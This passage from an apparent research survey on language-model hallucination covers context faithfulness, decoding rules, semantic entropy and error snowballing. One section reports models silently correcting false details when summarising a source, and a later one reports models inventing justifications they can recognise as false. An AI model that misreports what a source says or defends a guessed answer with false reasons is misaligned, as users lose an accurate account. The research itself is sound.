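Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama's answers and news summaries, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. A version trained on question answering had an AUROC of 0.85 on summaries, and one trained on summaries had an AUROC of 0.82 on question answering. A classifier that used the model's full internal state did about equally well. These scores assume that somebody has already picked out the passages to judge. With fixed chunks of eight tokens, which a system would have to use while writing, the AUROC fell to 0.66, compared with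 0.56 to 0.59 for classifiers based on the internal state.

They then had Llama generate eight candidates for each chunk and kept the one the classifier rated best. The share of XSum summaries without hallucinations rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring new models, also uses lookback ratios.

However, a model can attend to the right passage without using it. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, therefore measured the use of context and memory separately. For their context score, they took the 10% of context tokens that an attention head attended to most and measured how similar their internal representations were to that of the token being generated. Their memory score measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's prediction, because researchers think these layers store much of a Transformer's parametric knowledge.

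In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores in hallucinated responses. A detector that combined the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.75 on a set of human-annotated responses, compared with 0.73 for the best competing method. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are approximations. For example, a feed-forward layer can change a prediction for reasons other than recalling a fact.

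They also tested whether these components cause unfaithful responses. Disrupting the heads that copy information from the context, or amplifying the feed-forward layers they had identified, made faithful responses less probable, and the same changes elsewhere in the network had a smaller effect. They conclude that the model occasionally failed to attend to the relevant passage, but more often lost the information after its heads had attended to it. If so, "paying too little attention" inaccurately describes many failures of context faithfulness, even though they still come from relying too little on the source.

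### Training a model to follow its context

Developers can also reward faithfulness to the context during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a model without labeled answers, rewarding it according to the answer to an evaluation question, such as whether the context supports the response "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". The trained model did substantially better on a part of FaithEval whose passages contradict common knowledge, although none of its training data came from that test. Its accuracy on another set of questions fell slightly.

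This is good evidence that a model can learn a general habit of following its context. But by design, the reward doesn't measure whether the response is true, so we have no reason to expect the model to give better answers from memory.

### Different circuits for context and memory

The shared-causes view would be more plausible if a model used the same internal components to copy an answer from a document and to recall one from memory. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the set of components responsible for each, which they call a circuit.

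They wrote short documents for factual questions, such as where the Space Needle is, and altered them in two ways:

- To make the model answer from the document, they changed "Seattle" to a similar answer, "New York".
- To make it answer from memory, they replaced "Seattle" with a dash.

The researchers then ran the model on an unrelated prompt and copied the activity of one component from that run into the original run. If this made the model's original answer much less probable, the component was important for producing it. They repeated this for attention heads and feed-forward layers in Vicuna, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.

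About 10 attention heads could account for most answers from the document, while answers from memory required more than 30. Feed-forward layers were important for answers from memory in all three models. For answers from the document, they mattered little in Vicuna and Phi-3, but one such layer was important in Llama 3 8B. The two kinds of answer shared few of their most important components.

Even when a model answered from memory, certain attention heads attended strongly to the answer in the document. This supports Sun and colleagues' finding that a model can attend to information without using it. Basu and colleagues used one of these heads to find the relevant part of the document and added that part to the prompt, which improved results by up to 9%.

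The low overlap is some of the best evidence for the separate-explanation view because it concerns how models produce answers, not just how often they are right. But the experiment is weaker evidence about how a model chooses between a document and its memory. In the memory condition, the document had a dash in place of the answer, so the model had nothing to copy. That condition is closer to closed-book answering than to a real conflict between the document and the model's memory. Low overlap also doesn't guarantee that training one ability will leave the other unchanged, since training can alter every weight in the network.

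Language models can use more than one circuit to recall a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name before the model could give the right answer. These sets usually skipped some layers, and for most facts at least one alternative set also worked. Disabling the components that a model normally uses to recall a fact might therefore not remove its access to that fact.

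### Recognizing what the model knows

A model answering a closed-book question has no document to neglect, but it may neglect other information, such as signs that it doesn't know the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signs with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at once.

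Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature was active for unknown names of all four kinds, such as the invented player Wilson Brown and the film "20 Angry Men", while another was active for LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

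These features also affected whether the model answered. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. When they increased the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. It also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When they prevented the model from using that feature, it declined far less often. Increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

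The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by reducing the attention of heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. This suggests that some false answers from memory could arise when a model recognizes a name but has not stored the fact the user wants, so nothing stops it from answering.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) complicates this explanation. It contrasts its findings with a 2025 account in which a model abstains by default, recognizing a name suppresses the abstention, and hallucinations occur when this process fails. In the small model it examines, one feature helps produce the first word of a refusal, but a search through 32,768 features found no similar marker for wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned the topic or phrasing, so a developer could not detect these errors by watching for a single signal.

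The signs of error can be more specific when the prompt includes a document. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes features that respond to precise numbers missing from the retrieved passages, and others that respond to unsupported names or dates.

When a model neglects a source document or a signal that a name is unknown, it fails to use information it has, but only the document can supply the right answer.

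### When the source is wrong

Relying more on the source makes an output truer only if the source is accurate. In Shi and colleagues' tests, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA 30B's scores with both the original and the altered documents, which meant more true answers with the originals but more false answers with the altered ones.

A model that resists such errors can also cause problems. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that silently correct false statements in a source. A teacher might ask for a summary of a student's essay that calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. If the summary calls him Chinese, the teacher won't learn about the student's mistake.

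Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts, replaced names and other details with plausible but wrong ones, and asked models to summarize them. They counted a silent correction when the original detail appeared in the summary and the altered one did not. GPT-4o made silent corrections in 5.35% of cases and GPT-4.1 in about 6%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini made them about half as often as GPT-4o. In the Llama family, too, the 8-billion-parameter model made roughly twice as many as the 1-billion-parameter model.

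The rates depend heavily on where the altered details appear. GPT-4o corrected 11.81% of those in the first quarter of a text, but only 0.97% of those in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may attend more to the beginning, or that Wikipedia articles put important information there. A summary is also more likely to mention important information, and a model can correct a detail only if it mentions it. The overall rate of about 5% therefore probably understates how often a model corrects the altered details it includes.

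Telling the models to use only the given text, and no internal knowledge, cut these corrections roughly in half, so the models could evidently follow the source more closely than they did by default. Since some users would prefer the correction, the best response would often be to report what the source states and point out the error separately.

### How wording changes what a model relies on

Since an instruction can have such a large effect, describing a model as having one level of source reliance may be misleading. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested this by repeating a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues with 31 models. The standard prompt is a false statement followed by a question about it: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The study used 47,299 prompts about capitals, plus smaller sets about athletes, authors, companies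 and languages.

Wording greatly affected how often Qwen3-14B preferred the capital it had memorized, even though the false statement stayed the same. It never did so with the standard question, but it did in 71% of cases when the question became "The capital of Poland is", and in 95% when it became "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Fouilhé and colleagues report in their abstract that the largest effect of wording was 80 percentage points, but this example from their detailed results is a change of 95.

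Adding irrelevant text could have almost as large an effect. When the researchers inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers Pythia 2.8B took from the context rose from 29% to 93%. But the same kind of text lowered that share by 39 percentage points for a version of Ministral-3. Only a fluent passage elaborating on the false claim made all 31 models rely more on the context.

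Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect either. It reduced the use of memorized answers by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models, but increased it by 21 points in the instruction-trained Ministral models. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite a study in which heads that favored the context and heads that favored memory could switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly. The circuits Basu and colleagues found may therefore not behave the same way with every prompt.

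These figures may not match what chatbot users would see. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same plain text, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, and allowed at most 10 tokens when the models generated answers. This made the comparison fair in one sense, but it left reasoning models no room to work through the conflict. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. Still, the results show that a test with a single prompt can give a badly wrong estimate of how much a model relies on its context.

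Larger models generally favored memorized answers more often, partly because they had memorized more. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false statement, so their agreement with the context is weak evidence of faithfulness. Voita and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in translation, where systems with more training data relied on the source more. One study varied model size and the other varied the amount of training data, but the contrast is understandable. More sentence pairs help a translation system learn to use its source, while a larger language model also stores more facts that can compete with the source.

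## Whether the most probable output is the wrong one to choose

A translation system can make good use of its source and still return a bad translation if its developers use the wrong rule for choosing an output. Translation researchers found that the obvious rule, choosing the most probable complete output (the mode), often gives terrible translations. Beam search had hidden this problem because it usually fails to find the mode.

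### Empty translations

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the mode, the model's most probable translation, without listing every possible translation, which would be impossible. Each new token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation becomes less probable as it grows. Their program could therefore discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the most probable finished one found so far.

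Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the mode, or most probable output, for each of 2,169 English sentences in an English-to-German translation system. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was empty, meaning that no sequence of words was as probable as stopping immediately. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, it was almost always empty. Beam search missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences but had a BLEU score of 30.3, compared with 2.1 for returning the mode. Requiring a minimum length didn't solve the problem, because many of the modes were then only 30% to 50% as long as the source. Stahlberg and Byrne thought the cause was the model's bias toward short outputs.

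Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blamed the decision to search for the most probable translation. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence, picking each token with the probability the model gave it. In every language pair, at least two thirds of the sentences had no empty translation among the 1,000, and the rest usually had only one. The sampled translations also resembled human ones in length and word use, generally more closely than beam search outputs did.

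The most probable output could be this unrepresentative because probability was spread thinly across many outputs, so one could rank first with hardly any probability. For news translated between English and German, the 1,000 samples together accounted for only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average.

### Choosing the output most like the others

Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that picks the output most similar to the others. The system draws S random outputs, y₁ to y_S, and gives each candidate h the score

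(1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h)]

where u measures how similar two outputs are. The candidate with the highest score wins. An empty output resembles almost nothing else in the sample, so it scores badly even if it is the mode. Searching for the mode is a special case in which u is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others, as if a translation that differed by one word were worthless.

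With 30 samples per sentence, the results were mixed. On METEOR, a standard score of translation quality, the method averaged 26.0 for translation between English and either Nepali or Sinhala, while beam search averaged 24.3. These languages had little training data, and the gain came entirely from translations out of English. Between English and German, beam search scored higher, at 37.1 to 34.4. The most probable translation is a bad choice, but beam search often fails to find it and is hard to outperform.

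### Ten paraphrases and 365 birthdays

Two invented examples show what this diagnosis can explain about language models. In the first, a user asks why leaves are green. The model gives 6% probability to each of ten wordings of the correct answer, 10% to an empty output, and 1% to each of thirty different wrong answers. In the second, a user asks for a birthday the model never learned, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability.

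Let u be 1 if two outputs mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. With enough samples, a candidate's score is then the total probability of all outputs that share its meaning.

| | Green leaves | Birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable output | Empty, at 10% | All dates tie, at 0.27% |
| Chance that a random output is right | 60% | 0.27% |
| Score of the right answer | 0.60 | 0.0027 |
| Best score of any other answer | 0.10 | 0.0027 |
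| Choice under minimum Bayes risk | The right answer | Any date |

The model assigns high probability to the right explanation of why leaves are green, and it fails to answer only because the decoding rule searches for the single most probable output. A better decoding rule fixes this without any new information. For the birthday, every rule returns a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The diagnosis from translation therefore explains the failure on the leaves question but not the one on the birthday question. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which looks more like the second example.

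A less specific answer can help if the model has partial knowledge. Suppose it spread its probability only over dates in autumn. Each date would be unlikely, but the season would be certain. Kalai and colleagues note that a bluffing student or model answers "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

### The modes of language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search to find LLaMA-7B's most probable output for each of 1,000 instructions. That output was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

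Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's mode was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts with empty modes were generally open-ended. We would expect this from the example of the leaves, since an answer with few possible wordings has its probability split among fewer outputs. But it means the problem is mildest for the short factual questions researchers use to test closed-book answering.

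Yoshida and colleagues also showed that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose a share ε of the training examples is spread evenly over ten bad outputs, and the rest evenly over N good ones. A perfect model gives each bad output a probability of ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/N. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a good one ranks first as long as ε is below 1/3. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, a bad output ranks first once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. A trace of noise in the training data is therefore enough to make the mode bad, even though random samples would almost never include a bad output. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts Eikema and Aziz's conclusion that the mode is a poor summary, but treats why this happens as the more useful question.

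If noise is the cause, good outputs should appear once the bad ones are excluded. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length for a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The most probable translation overall was empty, but the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

### Random choices and wrong names

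Random sampling has the opposite weakness. In another of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, a perfect model has learned from 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A random sample will contain ten misspellings on average, whereas the mode will contain none. (They put the chance of a sample without errors at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled. About 1 sample in 38,000 would have no errors.)

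Something similar can happen with facts. A model may give most of its probability to 1961 as the year of Barack Obama's birth, but a random choice will sometimes produce 1962. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect by having models continue true or false statements and counting the share of names, dates and similar items in their continuations that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

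They compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with nucleus sampling, which chooses at random among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) had introduced nucleus sampling because searching for the most probable text produced bland or repetitive writing. When continuing true statements, the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, got 20.9% of these items wrong with greedy decoding and 33.3% with nucleus sampling. The greedy text was much more repetitive, and after a sentence about lung cancer, the model wrote the same estimate of new cases over and over.

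Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable output, but it favors probable text, and here that made the output more accurate. This is nearly the reverse of the translation finding. At least for models without instruction training, it also supports the survey that attributes hallucinations to random sampling, rather than the one that attributes them to consistently choosing the most probable tokens.

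Lee and colleagues also tried reducing the randomness as each sentence went on, since the first words of a sentence rarely make it false. In a smaller model, this lowered the error rate from 52.4% to 42.1%. Greedy decoding had a slightly lower error rate, 39.9%, but produced much more repetition.

Some errors remained under greedy decoding. The largest model named Gayle Forman as the author of a novel by Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so the model must have assigned a higher probability to the wrong name at that point in the text.

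### Voting across samples

A popular method called self-consistency samples several answers to a question and returns the most frequent one. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out that this is minimum Bayes risk decoding with exact matching. Since only the final answers need to match, the method can count solutions together when they reach the same answer in different words.

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) attributes the success of self-consistency to the way correct answers tend to cluster while errors disperse. A vote over many samples will nearly always be right if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50%, the vote will nearly always be wrong, and a single sampled answer would be a better choice.

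*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports such losses for small models on hard science problems when voting over 64 samples is compared with giving a single answer. Neither agreement among a few samples nor token entropy showed which problems were worth voting on. Voting can also hurt larger models. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about videos, compared with 78.5 for one ordinary run, because the runs often shared the same misreading.

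*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence about closed-book answers. The researchers asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and compared several ways of choosing among them.

| Answer chosen | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 13.3 |
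| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most frequent | 22.0 |
| Most probable | 22.3 |
| Rated highest by a classifier that reads the model's internal state | 23.7 |
| A correct one, whenever any of the samples is correct | 44.3 |

Choosing the most probable answer worked slightly better than greedy decoding, whereas in Stahlberg and Byrne's translation experiment, exact search for the most probable translation gave very poor results. Excluding random choice, the usable rules for choosing an answer differed by only 2.5 percentage points. Searching for the most probable output therefore does not seem to be a major cause of error in short factual answers.

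Some of the correct answers counted in the last row may be lucky guesses, as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge. A model that guessed birthdays at random would include the right date among 1,000 samples about 94% of the time. The last row therefore does not establish that the models had stored twice as many answers as they gave.

They also found knowledge that sampling didn't reveal. For 9% of the questions, the classifier rated the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. In a related example, Gemma 2 9B gave 76% probability to "BMW" and about 1% to "Volvo" when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Voting would return "BMW", but the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

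*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such failures by supplying the first token of an answer and letting the model complete it. It cites Calderon and colleagues, who found that frontier models are limited more by recall than by what they have stored. If so, improving how candidates are generated may help more than improving how one is chosen. One version of minimum Bayes risk decoding can construct an answer that isn't among the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) converts responses into a structure suited to the task and computes the best answer from them, which worked better than choosing among the raw texts.

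### Why more computation cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a limit that applies to voting, minimum Bayes risk decoding and long reasoning alike. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model, and R the response that a method produces by querying the model as often as it likes. Then

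I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, here a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the model contains no information about somebody's birthday, no way of processing its outputs can create any. When m answers are equally likely, it follows that

error rate ≥ 1 − [I(A; M) + log 2] / log m

For an unknown birthday, I(A; M) is 0 and m is 365, so the error rate must be at least 88%. The true rate is 99.7%, so the bound is loose, but it holds for any method without an outside source.

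Zhao and colleagues distinguish such questions from those where the information is available but the model needs more computation to use it. They gave GPT-5-mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

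Some models made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer without a tool, but mostly by abstaining. On SimpleQA, 93% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided by reasoning for longer became abstentions.

### Pooling probability by meaning

To decide when to abstain, a developer needs to know whether a model's samples differ in meaning or only in wording. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

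1. Draw several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group c to get P(c), and calculate −Σ P(c) log P(c) over the groups.

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c).

In the leaves example, the entropy over separate outputs is 3.3 (using natural logarithms). Pooling the ten correct wordings into one group with a probability of 60% reduces it to 1.9. For the birthday, the entropy is 5.9 either way, because each date has its own meaning. Ten samples cannot show the full difference, since the entropy of ten different answers is at most 2.3. But ten random birthdays have an 88% chance of all being different, so ten samples are usually enough to detect the uncertainty.

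Llama 2 Chat 70B behaved much like this when asked about a protein called STARD10. It gave a different function each time, such as regulating cell division or lipid metabolism. When asked which country has fado as its national music, it answered Portugal every time. The grouping can also be too strict. It separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

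Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of their questions because models given the passages made too few errors to study. So a source text can remove the uncertainty that semantic entropy is designed to detect.

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude misconceptions learned from training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) confirms that the measure detects errors poorly on TruthfulQA.

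### How post-training narrows the samples

Voting and semantic entropy both depend on variety among the samples, which post-training tends to reduce. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares the original and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The instruction-trained versions produced a much narrower range of stories, and the range was generally narrower in larger models.

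*The Alignment Tax* (2026) finds a similar change in answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions. Ten samples per question from the original Qwen3-14B fell into 9.3 groups on average, compared with 3.6 for the instruction-trained version. All ten fell into one group for 1% of questions with the original model and 28.5% with the instruction-trained one. However, the paper grouped answers by shared pairs of words rather than by meaning, so some of the lost variety may have been in phrasing, which would not affect whether an answer was true.

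Less variety in phrasing makes a bad mode less likely, as the lower rates of empty modes in Alpaca and Guanaco suggest. But if a model gives the same answer in every sample, voting returns that answer and semantic entropy is zero, whether or not it is right.

### When a better choice can help

Researchers can test whether a better way of choosing among a model's outputs would help by using questions with known answers. For each question, they would draw many samples, group them by meaning, and compare how often the correct answer appears with how often the most common wrong one does. Checking only whether any sample is correct isn't enough, because a model can produce a correct answer by chance.

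If the correct meaning has the largest share of the probability but the model's usual output doesn't express it, a better way of choosing the output will make the model more accurate. If the probability is spread over many meanings and none stands out, only abstaining will prevent an error, unless the model can look the answer up. If one wrong meaning dominates, as with the Volvo bus, voting will select it, and semantic entropy may be too low to make the model abstain. For a new question, there is no known correct answer to compare with, so semantic entropy can show whether the model's answers agree in meaning, but not whether the answer they agree on is correct.

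*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting corrected and newly introduced errors separately, because a small net gain can hide many of both. Gekhman and colleagues' table shows only the net effect. Replacing greedy decoding with a vote over 1,000 answers raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and 78% of the questions still had a wrong answer.

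## Exposure bias and errors that lead to further errors

A model can make a mistake partway through an output and then build on it, and choosing well among finished outputs does not prevent this. Translation researchers often blamed such errors on exposure bias, which comes from training only on correct preceding text.

Exposure bias can explain how one error leads to further errors, but not why the first one occurs. Much of the disagreement about exposure bias comes from experiments that measure only first errors or only the errors that follow.

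### Training a translation system on its own output

If teacher forcing is the problem, training a system on its own output should help. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with minimum risk training. They first trained a Transformer in the usual way. They then had it sample four translations, ỹ₁ to ỹ₄, of each source sentence x, and adjusted its weights to reduce the risk

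P(ỹ₁ | x) × Δ(ỹ₁, y) + … + P(ỹ₄ | x) × Δ(ỹ₄, y)

Here y is the human translation, and the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The loss Δ is 1 minus a version of BLEU, so it is close to 1 for a translation that shares almost no wording with y. Suppose there are only two samples, a fluent but unrelated one with probability 0.6 and loss 0.9, and a clumsy but related one with probability 0.4 and loss 0.5. The risk is 0.74. Moving 0.2 of the probability to the related translation lowers the risk to 0.66.

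Wang and Sennrich trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on medical text as well as text from computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. Annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Label smoothing, which two of the systems used, keeps a model from assigning too much probability to any one token.

| Training | Hallucinations on other subjects (%) | Hallucinations on medical text (%) |
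|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 35 | 2 |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 29 | not measured |
| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 33 | 1 |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 26 | not measured |

In one example, a verse of the Koran tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system trained only with teacher forcing translated this as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet. After minimum risk training, it produced "Do not apply to dleugner", which is also wrong but includes a garbled form of the German word for "denier".

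Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities of the words in the correct translation with those in a random medical sentence of the same length to find out why unfamiliar subjects caused so much trouble. On unfamiliar subjects, the teacher-forced system gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a sentence that began wrongly was penalized little for continuing. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two. On medical text, the system favored the correct first words much more strongly and so rarely began a wrong sentence. The unfamiliar subject therefore seems to have started the hallucinations, and exposure bias let them continue.

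The same finding partly explains the trouble with searching for the most probable translation. A wider beam search is more likely to keep a wrong beginning until probable later words make up for its low probability. Increasing the beam from 1 to 50 partial translations raised the hallucination rate from 27% to 39% for the teacher-forced system with label smoothing, and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training.

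Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is "partially to blame" for hallucinations, which seems right, since minimum risk training removed only about a fifth of them. Even a fifth may overstate the role of exposure bias, because minimum risk training does more than reduce it. It also changes the goal of training from predicting the next token to producing a good whole translation, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

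### How much errors accumulate

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, worked out how bad the problem could get in theory. Let ε be a model's average error per token when the preceding text is correct. The total error over T tokens then ranges from Tε, if mistakes have no effect on later tokens, to T²ε, if they increase later errors as much as possible.

They measured the total for GPT-2, a small early language model, by comparing its predictions with those of a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which stood in for a perfect model. The total grew faster than the length of the text. It was 61% above the minimum when GPT-2 always took the most probable token and 39% above it with random sampling. This confirms that errors accumulate, but the total was much closer to the minimum than to the worst case, which for 500 tokens would be 500 times the minimum.

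*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already concluded that exposure bias might be overestimated. The researchers trained a Transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either real text or text it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have grown with longer prefixes. On several automatic scores, they were less than 1% better for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, and the gap showed little sign of growing. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of a real prefix, the model soon returned to fairly normal prose.

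But these scores measure how closely the text resembles real articles and how varied it is, not whether it is true. In one sample, the model continued its own text about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, by claiming that he flew Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers". He and colleagues' experiment required only good English, which the model produced.

### False claims that a model can recognize

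Zhang and colleagues measured false statements in their study of snowballing. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 17%. Both nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then gave reasons. GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. When asked separately whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it correctly answered no. With separate questions like this, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67%.

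The first error has a plausible cause other than exposure bias. Zhang and colleagues argue that a Transformer cannot test whether a large number is prime, or trace a route through a dozen flights, in the computation it does for a single token, so its opening "yes" or "no" is partly a guess. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models erred on none of the senator questions, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But the new prompt did little to stop the remaining errors from leading to others, since about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still included a false claim that it could recognize as false.

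The prompt listed the flights, but the model had to recall the facts about senators from its parameters. Snowballing therefore affects both faithfulness to the context and factual accuracy about the world, which is good evidence for the view that the two kinds of error share causes.

It is weaker evidence for exposure bias in the original sense. In most of the correct text that a model is trained on, the reasons that follow an answer support it. A model could therefore learn to generate reasons for whatever answer it has just produced, even if it had no particular difficulty with unfamiliar text.

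Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who made the mistake. He placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right result. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special reasoning training was 64.5%.

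Tsui traces this to the examples used in fine-tuning. In ordinary collections, the typical response contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that can introduce a correction. In two large collections of responses by reasoning models, the typical response contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. Since the model could learn from written examples to recover from errors, teacher forcing itself may matter less than the lack of mistakes in the training text. Nobody has fully explained the effect. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that existing methods for improving self-correction include no formal account of why writing a token makes its error harder to detect.

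Most of these errors were inserted deliberately, however. When Tsui took mathematical and factual errors that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. He notes that the models could have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it. Either way, the high recognition rates in Zhang and colleagues' study, whose questions were chosen to produce snowballing, are probably unusual.

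### Errors planted in a model's history

A model can fail at a long task even if its errors have no effect on one another. If it is 99% accurate at each step, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. To show that errors lead to further errors, researchers need to change the errors in a model's history and see whether later accuracy changes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simple task. Models were given a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

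Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, while smaller ones had trouble with the length alone. But as the share of errors rose, the accuracy of even the largest models fell steadily. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models are good at continuing patterns, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. If so, we shouldn't expect larger models to be immune, since they are better at continuing patterns.

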